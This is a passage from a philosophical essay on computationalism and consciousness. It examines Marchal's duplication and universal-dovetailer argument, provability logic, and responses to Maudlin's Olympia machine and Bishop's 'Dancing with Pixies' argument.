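It is also unclear what the one half is the probability of. Standish says that even an omniscient god could not know what the traveller will experience next, because nothing makes one of the copies the real one and so the question is ill-posed. If that is right, the traveller in Brussels isn't ignorant of any fact about what he will experience next. Once he is in the closed booth, he doesn't know which city is outside the door, so one half is easy to defend. But Marchal needs the number to apply before departure, because physics makes predictions.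 A computationalist could say that the traveller should bet in Brussels as he would bet in the booth, but that is a principle about rational betting, and it doesn't follow from computationalism alone.

### Late copies, surviving originals and simulations

In step four, the copy in Washington is built immediately and the copy in Moscow is built a year later. Since no traveller's diary records a delay, Marchal concludes that the probabilities stay the same.

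This goes further than step two, which showed only that a delay leaves the *contents* of the diary unchanged. Suppose the staff in Moscow might lose the data during the year. The traveller's expectations in Brussels should then depend on how careful the staff are, even months after the other copy has appeared in Washington. Marchal accepts such consequences. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, he says that if a distant cosmic event rebuilt you in your present state, you would have to allow for it when predicting your next experience. He calls this first-person non-locality.

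In step five, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without harming him, and a copy appears in Amsterdam. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as destruction followed by instant rebuilding, so he concludes that the traveller should give the same probability to finding himself in Amsterdam as he gave to Moscow. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive, because the machine in Brussels only took a very detailed picture, and he asks why anyone should be afraid of a picture of himself.

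One could object using Robert Nozick's theory of personal identity, on which a person's future self is whoever continues him most closely. If closeness means continuity in space and time, the traveller stays in Brussels. Marchal replies that computationalism is incompatible with this measure of closeness. But a patient could say yes to the doctor and still hold that, when his original body survives, he stays in it. To rule this out, Marchal must also assume that whether I survive as a certain copy does not depend on what else exists far away. He states this assumption explicitly in *The Amoeba's Secret*.

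(The experiment can't prove computationalism to anybody. If the traveller was certain he would stay in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam will see that this was a mistake, but he will never convince the original.)

Step six puts the copies inside a computer that simulates Washington and Moscow. If the simulation is accurate enough, neither copy will notice for some finite time, just as a dreamer may not notice that he is dreaming. Marchal again concludes that the probabilities don't change.

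### Running every program

Step seven introduces the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs every program on every input. It can't finish one program before it starts the next, because some programs never stop, and the reasoning that Kleene used about Church's thesis shows that no mechanical test could weed them all out in advance. The dovetailer therefore does a little of each in turn. With three programs, the schedule might begin like this:

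| Round | Program 1 (never stops) | Program 2 (stops after two steps) | Program 3 (runs for a long time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |
| 4 | step 4 | finished | step 2 |

On a longer list, another program joins in every round, and step *j* of program *i* runs in round *i* + *j* − 1. The thousandth step of the thousandth program runs in round 1,999, after just under two million steps. To cover every input, we can list each program-input pair separately. The dovetailer never finishes, but it reaches every step of every program in a finite time. Marchal compares it to the Library of Babel, which contains all possible books, except that the dovetailer also produces all possible readers and their dreams.

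Now suppose that the universe is big and long-lasting enough for a dovetailer to run forever inside it. You are about to let go of a pencil. According to computationalism, some program can reproduce your present state, so the dovetailer will reach that state. It will do so infinitely often, in programs that then continue in different ways. If the earlier steps are right, what you should expect to see next depends on all of these copies, however late they come, wherever they are and whether or not their surroundings are simulated.

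Marchal concludes that physics must be a *measure* on computations, which assigns them weights. These weights would have to determine how strongly someone in a given state should expect each continuation. A law of physics would hold across the continuations in general. The existence of the moon would be "geography", a feature of some histories that no law requires.

Marchal separates the claim that physics must reduce to such a measure from an account of how it does. The seven steps argue only for the claim, and they don't establish that a suitable measure exists.

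### A universe too small for the dovetailer

An obvious objection is that no dovetailer ever runs for long enough. A programmer could start one today, but the universe might end before it reached a single conscious program. Standish says the physical hardware could then affect what we observe, because it would determine which experiences occur. Marchal thinks this objection is ad hoc but grants that it is logically possible, so he needs the filmed graph, his step eight, to answer it. If an experience doesn't depend on physical activity, it doesn't matter whether a physical dovetailer runs. The truths of arithmetic already include every result the dovetailer could reach, since "this program stops" is equivalent to saying that some number has a certain checkable property.

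He also mentions a shorter argument, which uses Occam's razor. If somebody derived the laws of physics from computations alone, the physical universe would be an unnecessary hypothesis. But nobody can use this argument until the derivation exists.

Arithmetic may not contain computations in the sense Marchal's argument requires. Some number encodes every step of a given run, whatever anyone thinks. But a number that encodes a list of states looks like a record, and Marchal denies that the film of Alice's dream computes anything because it is only a record. He can reply that arithmetic, unlike the film, includes the counterfactuals. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a computation has to happen, because truths about numbers aren't events. *The Many Computations Interpretation* is also computationalist, but it ties conscious observations to computations that physical systems perform.

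Arithmetical realism, the view that statements about numbers are true independently of us, doesn't imply that their truth is enough for a toothache. Marchal reaches this stronger claim by eliminating the alternatives, but he hasn't ruled out the possibility that a machine's idle parts matter to its experience.

Standish raises a different objection to the last step. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the situations that would activate Olympia's spare copies of Klara occur in other branches of the universe. The copies run there, so they aren't inert. He concludes that computationalism and parallelism conflict only in a single universe that is too small to run the dovetailer.

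This helps parallelism less than it seems to. A copy of Klara running in another branch affects the arm in this one no more than Maudlin's metal strip does. Anyone who says the copy contributes to the toothache here has given up the idea that an experience depends on the activity of the machine that has it.

Standish argues that the objection doesn't block Marchal's conclusion. A quantum multiverse contains all possible human experiences, he says, so it counts as big enough for the first seven steps, and physics again depends on computations alone. But even if every experience occurs somewhere, the laws of the multiverse might determine how much weight each one has. Standish says the underlying physics could cause only a "subtle departure" from the dovetailer's weights. Until we know what those weights predict, we can't tell whether the departure would be subtle.

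### White rabbits

The dovetailer runs histories in which the pencil falls, but also histories in which it rises and turns into a white rabbit. Marchal admits that his argument seems to make the future far too uncertain. The *measure problem* is to find weights for the histories that make the white-rabbit ones very rare, without assuming the physics we want to explain.

Standish proposes a measure in an appendix. He starts with a universal machine whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, chosen so that no program is the beginning of another. The weight of a computation *c* is

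μ(*c*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that eventually carry out *c*.

The weight of *c* is the probability of getting a program that carries out *c* by tossing a coin for each digit. If only the programs 10 and 110 carry out *c*, its weight is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Shorter programs add more weight. A program for a lawful world may be short, while one that adds a rabbit at a particular moment needs extra instructions, so there is some reason to hope that rabbits will have little weight.

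Standish notes that the weights of all the moments of experience add up to infinity, because every computation divides at the next step into more specific ones, each with its own weight. The measure therefore doesn't define how likely one experience is among all experiences, but he says that we can still compare the weight of a continuation with the weight of the present state.

But these ratios are not yet probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. Suppose program 10 goes through your present state and then makes the pencil fall, while 110 is a small dovetailer that runs both the falling and the rising. The present state and the falling pencil each have weight 3/8, and the rising pencil has weight 1/8. The ratios are then 1 for falling and 1/3 for rising, which add up to 4/3. We would need another rule to turn them into probabilities, and another to determine which computations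 are conscious and which amount to the same experience.

The weights also depend on the machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Standish claims that his measure is the same for every universal machine. He supports this with a formula that expresses the measure in terms of itself, but its coefficients still contain program lengths.

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, accepts that the choice of machine makes a difference and counts as predictions only what comes out the same for every choice. He represents an observer's state as a string of bits and postulates that the chance of the next bit depends on a similar sum over program lengths. Without assuming an external world, he derives from this postulate that, in the long run, things will look to observers as if they lived in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. This is the sort of result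 Marchal needs, but Müller postulates the measure, which Marchal hopes to derive from computationalism. Müller makes no claim about consciousness, and he can't yet deal with observers who forget things. In the preprint he said that the theory predicts some basic quantum phenomena, but in the published version he claims only that it might explain them.

### What a machine can prove about itself

Marchal looks for the logic that certainties would obey whatever the exact weights are, without trying to calculate the weights. He does this by studying what an ideal machine can prove about itself. The machine is a theorem-prover that can prove a fair amount of arithmetic and proves only truths. When Marchal says that it "believes" a statement, he means only that it can prove it.

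Because numbers can encode proofs, some of the machine's theorems are about what it can prove. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence equivalent to the statement that the machine can't prove that sentence. If the sentence were false, the machine could prove it, and so could prove a falsehood. So the sentence is true, and the machine can't prove it.

The logician M. H. Löb published a stranger result in 1955. If the machine can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*", it can prove *p* itself. The proof resembles a joke argument about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The machine can't reproduce this argument because its language can't define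 truth for its own sentences. But the language can define provability, and replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into a proof of Löb's theorem.

Let *p* be "0 = 1". The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 isn't provable", which means the machine is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a machine that could prove this would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent machine of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

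In 1976, Robert Solovay described two systems of logic that Marchal calls G and G\*. G contains exactly the general principles about provability that the machine can prove, and G\* contains all those that are true. The statement that the machine is consistent belongs to G\* but not to G. Marchal calls G\* the machine's "guardian angel", and he uses the statements that are in G\* but not in G to represent truths about oneself that one can't demonstrate to anybody.

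He then takes an idea from Plato's *Theaetetus*, that knowledge is belief that is also true, and defines further relations between the machine and a statement *p*:

| Relation | Definition | What Marchal uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| belief | the machine can prove *p* | third-person description |
| knowledge | it can prove *p*, and *p* is true | the first person |
| bet | it can prove *p*, and it can't prove not-*p* | prediction and observation |
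| correct bet | both conditions on a bet hold, and *p* is true | sensation |

All four relations hold for the same statements, because this machine proves only truths. But the machine can't prove that they coincide, because to do so it would have to prove that it never errs. From the machine's point of view, the relations therefore obey different logics. For example, it can always prove "if *p* is known, then *p*", which follows from the definition, but it can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" only when it can prove *p*. Marchal regards this as a mathematical counterpart of the difference between the traveller's diary and the observer's.

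### The match with quantum logic

If *p* is certain, then not-*p* shouldn't be certain as well. A machine can't prove that its own proofs meet this condition, because it can't rule out that it is inconsistent and proves everything. Bets meet the condition by definition, so Marchal uses them to represent events with probability one. He also restricts *p* to statements like "this program stops", which a dovetailer can verify by running the program.

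Marchal shows that, for such statements, the true logic of bets contains the principle that if *p* is true, it is certain that *p* is possible. In 1974, Robert Goldblatt proved that a minimal quantum logic can be translated into a system that has the same principle among its axioms. Quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann developed in the 1930s, is the logic of yes-or-no statements about quantum systems.

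The results of Gödel, Löb, Solovay and Goldblatt are theorems, and Marchal's claim that the principle holds in his logic is also mathematical, but the link to physics is a suggestion. Goldblatt's system has a rule that anything provable in it is also certain. Marchal's logic lacks this rule, so Goldblatt's theorem doesn't carry over as it stands. Marchal calls this the "bad news". He also has doubts about his definitions. He once thought that restricting the logic of knowledge to verifiable statements made it trivial, until Éric Vandenbussche pointed out a mistake. With the mistake corrected, the restricted logic also contains the principle and has the missing rule, so it is another candidate for the logic of physics.

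The principle also isn't specific to quantum theory, since it holds in S5, a standard logic of possibility in which every possible situation is accessible from every other. Marchal lists as an open question whether his logics violate Bell's inequalities, the limits on correlations between distant measurements that quantum systems are known to exceed. He hopes, but has not shown, that his logics lead to the mathematical spaces in which physicists represent quantum states.

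A 2013 seminar abstract from IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels where Marchal worked, describes his assumption as "empirically testable, and partially tested". The partial match with quantum logic is some evidence for the assumption, because he might have found a logic that clashed with it. But the match doesn't yield any probability that an experimenter could check. *The Many Computations Interpretation* treats deriving the Born rule as the central unsolved problem even for people who start from the quantum wave function, and Marchal has to derive the wave function as well.

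## Keeping both: idle parts as part of the physical basis

Marchal has to derive the laws of physics from arithmetic because he concludes that experience depends on nothing physical. The example of Maudlin's machine, Olympia, doesn't require that conclusion. The strips of metal between Olympia's frozen gears don't change its activity, but they are still a physical difference, so a computationalist can still hold that two systems alike in *everything* physical have the same experience.

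Maudlin supplies much of this reply himself. Discussing the pinball machine with missing pins, he grants that the counterfactuals "supervene on the entire physical state of the system". He denies only that they supervene on the processes going on at the time. A computationalist can accept both statements and conclude that experience depends on the counterfactuals. Experience then does not supervene on the system's activity, but it still supervenes on the system's entire physical state. This weaker supervenience may be all that many materialists ever wanted.

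Maloney (1999) argues that parts that do nothing on a particular run still belong to the system and help determine which program is running. He made the argument in *Re: Implementation*, a post to an internet discussion group in which Marchal also took part. He thinks supervenience on activity is probably true of brains but false of Olympia, and that it fails there because of the lengths Maudlin goes to in building the machine. He has a point about the evidence, since activity and counterfactuals normally go together in a brain. We therefore can't use evidence from brains to determine which of the two experience would depend on in a machine that separates them.

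Maloney also accuses Maudlin of cheating by building a record of one particular run into the machine. He thinks this is close to choosing labels for a rock. But the rock's labels cover a single run, whereas Olympia handles all sixteen tapes of the parity program correctly. Engineers also build records of earlier runs into ordinary computers. A cache stores the result of a calculation so that the processor can look it up next time and recalculate only if something has changed. If a cache doesn't stop a computer from running its program, it is hard to see why Olympia's arm should.

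His last argument is that if consciousness is computational and physical processes can compute, then physical processes can be conscious, so Maudlin would have to show that nothing physical ever computes. But Maudlin does not need to show this, because he rejects the premise that consciousness is computational.

### What a computationalist gives up

Giving up supervenience on activity would make little difference in the laboratory. A toothache at 12:05 can depend on the whole state of the brain at 12:05, which can be timed as exactly as the brain's activity. A brain's wiring also changes little in a few minutes, so researchers who record the same firing pattern twice in a row can normally infer the same experience. They would have to check the wiring only in unusual cases such as Maudlin's cut synapse.

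Anaesthesia doesn't help decide the matter either. Klein's 2018 chapter on Maudlin mentions xenon, a chemically inert gas that removes consciousness at high concentrations. But xenon is inert only in that it rarely forms chemical bonds. It still acts on nerve cells, whereas Maudlin's strips act on nothing.

The real loss is a simple picture of how an experience ends. Maudlin asks how the rest of the machine could "know" that the strips are there. A computationalist can answer that it doesn't have to. If someone slits a spare tyre, the driver immediately stops being ready for a puncture, though no signal travels from the boot to the engine, because having a sound spare is part of being ready. In the same way, having sound chains and unobstructed gears could be part of what it is to have a toothache.

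This answer removes the appearance of action at a distance, but it makes a toothache more like readiness for a puncture than most people would expect. Readiness depends on what would happen if there were a puncture, whereas a toothache seems to depend on what is happening now.

It is also hard to say where the system ends. Suppose nobody touches Olympia's gears, but a watchman stands beside the machine and intends to smash it if the second float rises. On the original tape the float stays down, so he never moves. He changes what the machine would do on other tapes, in the same way as a strip in the second copy of Klara would. If the strip can end the toothache, apparently the watchman can too, and the pain then depends on the intentions of someone outside the machine. A computationalist can say that the watchman isn't part of Olympia, and that a machine table describes only what a machine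 does when left alone. But the strip isn't attached to Olympia either. The obvious reason for counting the strip as a part is that it would interfere on other tapes, which is also true of the watchman.

### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle thinks Maudlin confuses a program with the particular calculations a machine carries out. She imagines a machine that multiplies numbers, with the water level in each tank standing for a number. If one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, the answer is always zero, so the hose apparatus only has to knock out stoppers and let tanks drain. To make this a multiplying machine, we have to add floats and other machinery for 3 × 4 and all the other products, and this extra machinery never moves when one of the numbers is zero. Reasoning like Maudlin's would show that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible, which Hardcastle considers absurd.

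Her solution is to distinguish doing a single calculation from running a program. Whether a machine is multiplying two particular numbers depends on what it is doing at the time, but whether it is running a multiplication program also depends on what it would have done with other numbers. She draws the same distinction for experience. Being in a particular conscious state depends on present activity, but a conscious system must also be able to have other conscious states given other inputs. Olympia's arm could therefore have the toothache by itself without being a conscious system.

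She accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into a pattern that matched her brain state on waking that morning, the leaves would for a moment have the experience she had then. They still wouldn't be a conscious system, because a moment later they wouldn't match anyone's brain.

Maudlin could accept everything Hardcastle says about multiplication. Nobody has a strong reason to think that running a multiplication program depends only on present activity, so we can drop that assumption without loss when a case like hers comes up. Maudlin argues that we can't drop it for a toothache, because a toothache exists only in being felt. Her example shows that his argument needs a special premise about experience, which he has given.

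Hardcastle also has to say which feature of the activity determines the experience. In one place, she says it is the right pairing of input and output, but as she points out, many programs share any given pairing. On the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, the parity program leaves 1, 1, 0, 1, and so does a program that writes 1, 1, 0, 1 on every tape. If, under computationalism, one of these programs gave a toothache and the other gave no experience, we could not tell from the pairing which had happened. In another place, she says that what matters is the right neurons firing in the right order. That is more definite, but then the physical pattern determines the experience without any contribution from the program.

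The leaves show this because they form a pattern without running a program. No leaf's position affects how another leaf moves, and computationalists cited the same lack of interaction when they denied that Zuboff's scattered neurons were conscious. Hardcastle's view is consistent, but she keeps supervenience on activity by giving up most of what made computationalism a theory of experience.

### An input that does no work

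Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, denies that Olympia is computing. He holds that a machine computes something from an input only if the input is an active cause of the machine's activity. Klara meets this condition. It lowers a float into the first trough, the water holds the float up, and this makes the gears turn one way instead of another. In Olympia, the contents of the troughs don't determine how the arm moves.

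If Barnes is right about what "running a program" means, Maudlin's argument fails at its first step. Olympia isn't running the program on this tape, with or without the chains, so a computationalist can say that it never has a toothache. All three of Maudlin's conditions could then be true.

But the water in the troughs helps keep the arm moving by preventing the floats from stopping it. When the latch opens at the first trough, the float stays up only because there is water under it. If the float had dropped, it would have started a copy of Klara and stopped the arm.

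Barnes could reply that preventing an interruption isn't *active* causation. But ordinary computers depend on similar causes. In a simple transistor version of a NOR gate, the power supply keeps the output voltage high unless an input switches on and drains it. When both inputs are 0, the output is 1 because nothing drains it. A rule that excludes Olympia because its input only lets something continue might also exclude a computer made of these gates whenever their inputs were 0.

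Maudlin could also rebuild Olympia to satisfy the condition. Suppose that the arm stops at each trough and moves on only when a float in the expected position trips a lever. Each trough then plays an active part in moving the arm. If we unhook the copies of Klara, the machine works like a combination lock. It reaches the end of the row on 1, 0, 1, 1 and stops at the first wrong digit on the other fifteen tapes. The machine no longer computes a constant function, so Maudlin would have to argue that it is still too trivial to give anything a toothache, and few computationalists would want to rest their theory on denying that.

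### Dispositions of the parts that move

Klein (2008) also tries to stop idle parts from mattering, but he does so by changing the theory of implementation. His dispositional theory uses the idea of a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass tends to break if dropped. On this theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs even if it could not run it on others.

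When Klara runs the parity program on the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, it uses only three of the four lines in its table, because it never reads a 0 in the even state. Suppose someone removes the gear for the unused line. By Maudlin's standard, Klara no longer satisfies the table, so it isn't running the parity program, even on a tape where the missing gear would have stayed still. If the gear is superfluous on this run, as Klein's theory suggests, Klara is still running the program. The remaining gears respond to the tape and give the right answer on five of the sixteen possible four-digit tapes, including this one.

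If idle structure never matters, the frozen copies in Olympia don't matter either, so Olympia and the bare arm must either both run the program or both fail to. The arm would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained, so the natural conclusion is that neither runs it. A strip of metal then couldn't end a toothache, just as a stone lying next to the machine couldn't.

Klein's theory needs to set a minimum number of inputs that a system must handle to count as running a program. The rebuilt Olympia that works like a lock has dispositions too. It tends to move on from the first trough if that trough is full, and to fill the second trough and move on if that one is empty. If handling one tape is enough, the lock seems to run the parity program on that tape.

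One difference is that Klara uses the same gear at the first and fourth troughs, because it reads a 1 in the even state both times, whereas the lock has a separate lever for each trough. A computationalist could require the same mechanism to produce every occurrence of a step, as Chalmers once suggested. But this rule wouldn't distinguish Klara from the lock on a run that used each line of the table only once.

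### Olympia as a machine with an oracle

Klein (2015), in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, by contrast, accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it does so as a Turing machine. O-machines, which Turing introduced in 1939, are Turing machines that can also consult an "oracle", which answers certain questions in a single step by unspecified means. Klein argues that a machine that merely reproduces a series of changes set up in advance is an O-machine, even if it would behave like a Turing machine on other tapes.

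His reason concerns *interventions*, which are changes made to one part of a system to see what else changes. He identifies a machine's basic operations with the most elementary places where we can intervene. Suppose Klara is running on 1, 0, 1, 1, and just before the third trough somebody switches it from the odd state to the even state. It now reads 1 and writes 1, then reads 1 and writes 0, so the tape ends up as 1, 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0, 1. Nobody can do this to Olympia's arm, because for the arm, being in the odd state *is* being over the second or third trough. The only way to change its state is to move it. If we push it straight to the fourth trough, it skips the third and the tape ends up as 1, 1, 1, 1.

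The two machines give the same output for every tape, but they respond differently when someone interferes halfway through a run. If Klein is right to put them in different classes, a strange result about Olympia does not undermine a philosophical argument about Turing machines.

Maudlin could make Olympia harder to tell apart from Klara by mounting a wheel showing "even" or "odd" on the arm and having the track turn it to the right position at each trough. A feeler would check the wheel and, if anyone had moved it, start an extra copy of Klara frozen in the other state. Turning the wheel to "even" before the third trough would now lead to 1, 1, 1, 0, as it should. As long as nobody touched the wheel, the extra copies would stay as still as the old ones. Klein would presumably still call this an O-machine until one of the copies took over. But since he could no longer justify that by how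 the machine responds to turning the wheel, he would have to appeal to which parts are active.

In his 2018 chapter, Klein defines computationalism broadly, as the thesis that experience supervenes on computational properties. He says Maudlin's argument uses a narrower definition, that some Turing machine can be conscious. Under the broad definition, if a machine's architecture is one of its computational properties, Klara and Olympia can differ in experience even though they have the same machine table. But then a machine table no longer settles whether a system is conscious, and the table was what made computationalism more precise than other kinds of functionalism.

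### Organisation and the dancing colours

None of these replies gives much reason to think that experience depends on organisation in the first place. Chalmers offers a reason in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and still broadly agreed with when a journal accepted it almost unchanged nearly twenty years later.

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its *causal topology*. A property is an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves this pattern, such as stretching the system or replacing a part with another that does the same job. Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane keeps its causal topology when we move it to the ground, but it is no longer flying. If we replace the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste. Chalmers's principle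 of organisational invariance holds that conscious experience is an organisational invariant.

His argument starts by supposing the opposite, that a brain of neurons and a brain of silicon chips have the same causal topology but different experiences. We could turn one into the other by replacing a few neurons at a time while keeping the pattern of interaction the same. Somewhere along the way, two systems must differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. Perhaps one sees red where the other sees blue.

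Chalmers then installs the second system's silicon circuit in the first system as a backup, with a switch between it and the neurons it would replace. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue, and flipping it back restores the red. But the pattern of interaction never changes, so the person never says or does anything different. If noticing is a matter of how a system functions, the person never notices the change either. Chalmers finds it absurd that someone's colour experience could switch back and forth without the person being able to notice, and he concludes that systems with the same causal topology have the same experience.

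This leaves the Olympia case open. The metal strips change the causal topology, since the gears could no longer turn one another. The principle therefore allows the toothache to stop when the strips go in, but doesn't require it to, because the principle doesn't imply that every change in topology changes experience. Someone could accept the whole argument about the switch and still think that only the connections in use matter.

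The argument about the switch may even count against the idea that the strips matter. Suppose someone slides the strips in and out while the arm is moving. If the strips matter, the toothache comes and goes without any change in what the machine does, which looks very like the dancing colours. Chalmers could reply that the person with the switch can notice things but misses the change, whereas a jammed Olympia has lost most of its ability to notice anything. Mark Bishop raises a related objection, in which he removes a program's unused transitions.

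Olympia may not satisfy Chalmers's definition of implementation anyway, because he requires each component of a computation to have its own physical region. While the arm is moving, its position has to represent two components, the machine's state and the location of its head. But the wheel showing "even" or "odd" would remove this defect, so relying on the defect would be risky for a computationalist.

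### Intrinsic partitions

Kanai and Ma keep Chalmers's idea that organisation matters but want a stricter account of when two systems have the same organisation. They distinguish *implementing* a computation from *intrinsically realising* it. A system implements a computation if its physical states can be grouped so that the groups follow the right transitions across the relevant inputs. It intrinsically realises the computation only if those groups also make a difference to how the system behaves and responds to interference.

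A way of dividing a system's physical states into groups is called a *partition*. Kanai and Ma count a partition as intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

- Physical processes inside the system take it from one group of states to another.
- Interventions change these transitions in a regular, lawful way.
- Renaming the variables makes no difference to the structure.
- What the states do, and not what somebody takes them to mean, determines how we group them.
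- The present group, together with any input and intervention, determines the next group.

They illustrate the idea with a machine that has two parts, x and y, and an input. At each step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if the old x and the input differ and 0 if they match. The output is x. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, and the inputs are 0, 1, 0, the machine outputs 1, 0, 1, 1. If somebody sets y to 0 after the first step, it outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 instead. A device that replays a recording of 1, 0, 1, 1 fails the test because it has no part corresponding to y, so nobody can intervene on y to get the second result.

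So does a table that lists the correct output for every sequence of inputs. This is a change from Kanai and Ma's earlier work, in which they identified a system's states entirely by their effects on future output. By that standard, a complete table would be equivalent to the machine, and Olympia would be equivalent to Klara.

Kanai and Ma also consider an "unfolded" version with a separate x and y for every moment, each of which the machine uses once. This version also gives the right outputs, but to hold y at 0 throughout a run, we would have to intervene on a whole series of parts instead of one. They conclude that it is organised differently from the original, but leave open whether the difference matters to consciousness.

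Olympia is harder to exclude. A part that is idle during the actual run seems to meet the conditions on interventions and renaming, although they say it fails them. Lifting Olympia's second float always starts the second copy of Klara and stops the arm, and renaming the parts doesn't change this. None of the five conditions refers to what happens on the actual run. Their definition of a state's role also includes how the system would respond to every admissible intervention, so the frozen copies appear to count as part of the physical basis again.

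The separate requirement of activity excludes Olympia. In Kanai and Ma's terms, the parts supporting the counterfactuals must be "load-bearing" during the run. Olympia's frozen copies don't meet this requirement, but y in the two-part machine does, because the machine reads and rewrites it at every step.

Without something like the five conditions, an observer could choose the states after the event and find any computation in a rock. That reason for the conditions is independent of Olympia. The requirement of activity needs a different defence, because Olympia's states aren't arbitrary in that way. The obvious defence is that present experience should depend on what is presently going on. This is reasonable, but it is also Maudlin's supervenience thesis, so a computationalist who accepts the requirement for this reason has accepted his premise.

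The requirement also needs to be stricter, because Maudlin could give each copy of Klara a small job, such as turning a gear that helps push the arm along. The copies would then be active in producing the present state, but the job would have nothing to do with their ability to take over on another tape. Kanai and Ma would have to require that the same activity both produce the present state and support the counterfactuals, which is close to the condition Maudlin proposed for brains.

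### Verdicts on the parity machine

Nobody thinks that working out parities hurts. But suppose that the parity program did give a toothache on the tape 1, 0, 1, 1. A computationalist who accepted one of these replies would then have to answer as follows:

| Reply | Does Olympia run the program? | Does Olympia have the toothache? | Does the arm alone have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole physical state | yes | yes | no |
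| Hardcastle | yes | yes | yes, but it isn't a conscious system |
| Barnes | no | no | no |
| Klein, 2008 | no, if the arm has no disposition to respond to the tape | no | no |
| Klein, 2015 | it computes, but not as a Turing machine | undecided | undecided |
| Chalmers | only if the arm's position can stand for two components | only if it runs the program | no |
| Kanai and Ma | it implements the program but doesn't realise it | no | no |

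Barnes, Klein in 2008, and Kanai and Ma can all deny that a strip of metal ever ends a toothache. They do this by separating active parts from idle ones, which is easy in Olympia because the arm and the copies of Klara are different objects, but harder in an ordinary machine.

Suppose Klara is running normally and, in the even state, a single wheel handles both digits, turning left for 0 and right for 1. On the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, the wheel turns right at the first and fourth troughs and never turns left. Now suppose it develops a crack that would make it break if it turned left. If the wheel counts as one part, then an active part has lost a disposition, so the computation has changed and the toothache may have changed too, even though every movement is the same as before. Maudlin's rusty chain raises the same problem, but here the damage is in a part that moves.

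A defender could treat the side of the wheel that would turn left as a separate, idle part. But then it would be hard to object to separating the teeth that engage at the first trough from those that engage at the fourth. If we keep dividing, each part of Klara does one thing once, as in the unfolded machine. We can then no longer distinguish a working Klara from a replay by pointing to parts that would have responded differently. The defender therefore needs an intermediate level of detail for deciding what counts as a part. Kanai and Ma call the choice of level the "grain-selection problem" and leave it open. They say their main results hold once a level has been fixed, but whether the cracked wheel matters depends on which level is chosen.

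## Does what a system would have done affect what it feels?

A crack in one of Klara's wheels changes only what Klara would have done on another tape, as long as that wheel never turns the wrong way. If such cracks can end a toothache, it makes sense to ask when the toothache ends as they accumulate. Mark Bishop, then a computer scientist at the University of Reading, used this question to argue against computationalism, considering a robot's program instead of wheels.

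### Deleting the branches a robot never takes

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, begins with a simple machine that Turing described. A wheel with three positions clicks round to the next position every second unless somebody puts on a brake:

| Brake | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **off** | to 2 | to 3 | to 1 |
| **on** | stays at 1 | stays at 2 | stays at 3 |

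Suppose the wheel starts at position 1, with the brake on for two clicks and then off for three. It goes through positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1. This run never uses the entries for braking at position 2 or 3, so deleting them wouldn't affect it.

Bishop imagines a robot whose program, according to a computationalist, gives it experiences. The robot stares at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. Its program branches at many points, where the next step depends on the input. Since the input stays the same, the robot never takes some of these branches, and Bishop deletes them one at a time. He ends up with a clockwork robot that goes through a fixed series of states and would report red whatever was in front of it.

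Anyone who thinks counterfactuals matter to experience has to say that the first robot sees red, the clockwork one doesn't, and the experience fades or stops somewhere in between. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking a branch that neither of them takes. Bishop finds it implausible that this could affect what a robot experiences, so he concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience. With Putnam's labels, a rock goes through the same series of states as the clockwork robot, so it would have the experience too. Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, calls this the "Dancing with Pixies" argument because it implies that, if computationalism is true, little minds are everywhere. He rejects computationalism to avoid that result.

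Deleting unused branches isn't enough to produce clockwork. On the run above, the wheel stays at position 1 while the brake is on and leaves it once the brake is off. Both entries are in use, so the wheel still has to respond to the brake. To remove that response, Bishop switches to a wheel with six positions, one for each moment of the run, and labels positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the new wheel as position 1 of the old one. This replaces working parts as well as removing idle ones. The last stage of the transformation so changes the activity, and someone who ties experience to activity can say that the experience stops there.

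Douglas Hofstadter's objection to such arguments is that we can choose the labels only after the program has run. Bishop answers that we can run the robot again with the same input, this time knowing in advance which states will occur. A computationalist who says that the robot saw red the first time must say the same about the second. Bishop doesn't think randomness helps the computationalist either. We can split any machine that behaves randomly into a deterministic machine and a source of random symbols, and for a limited time a good enough pseudo-random generator can replace that source undetected. If randomness made a difference to the experience, the experience would have to depend on where the symbols came from.

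### Chalmers's reply

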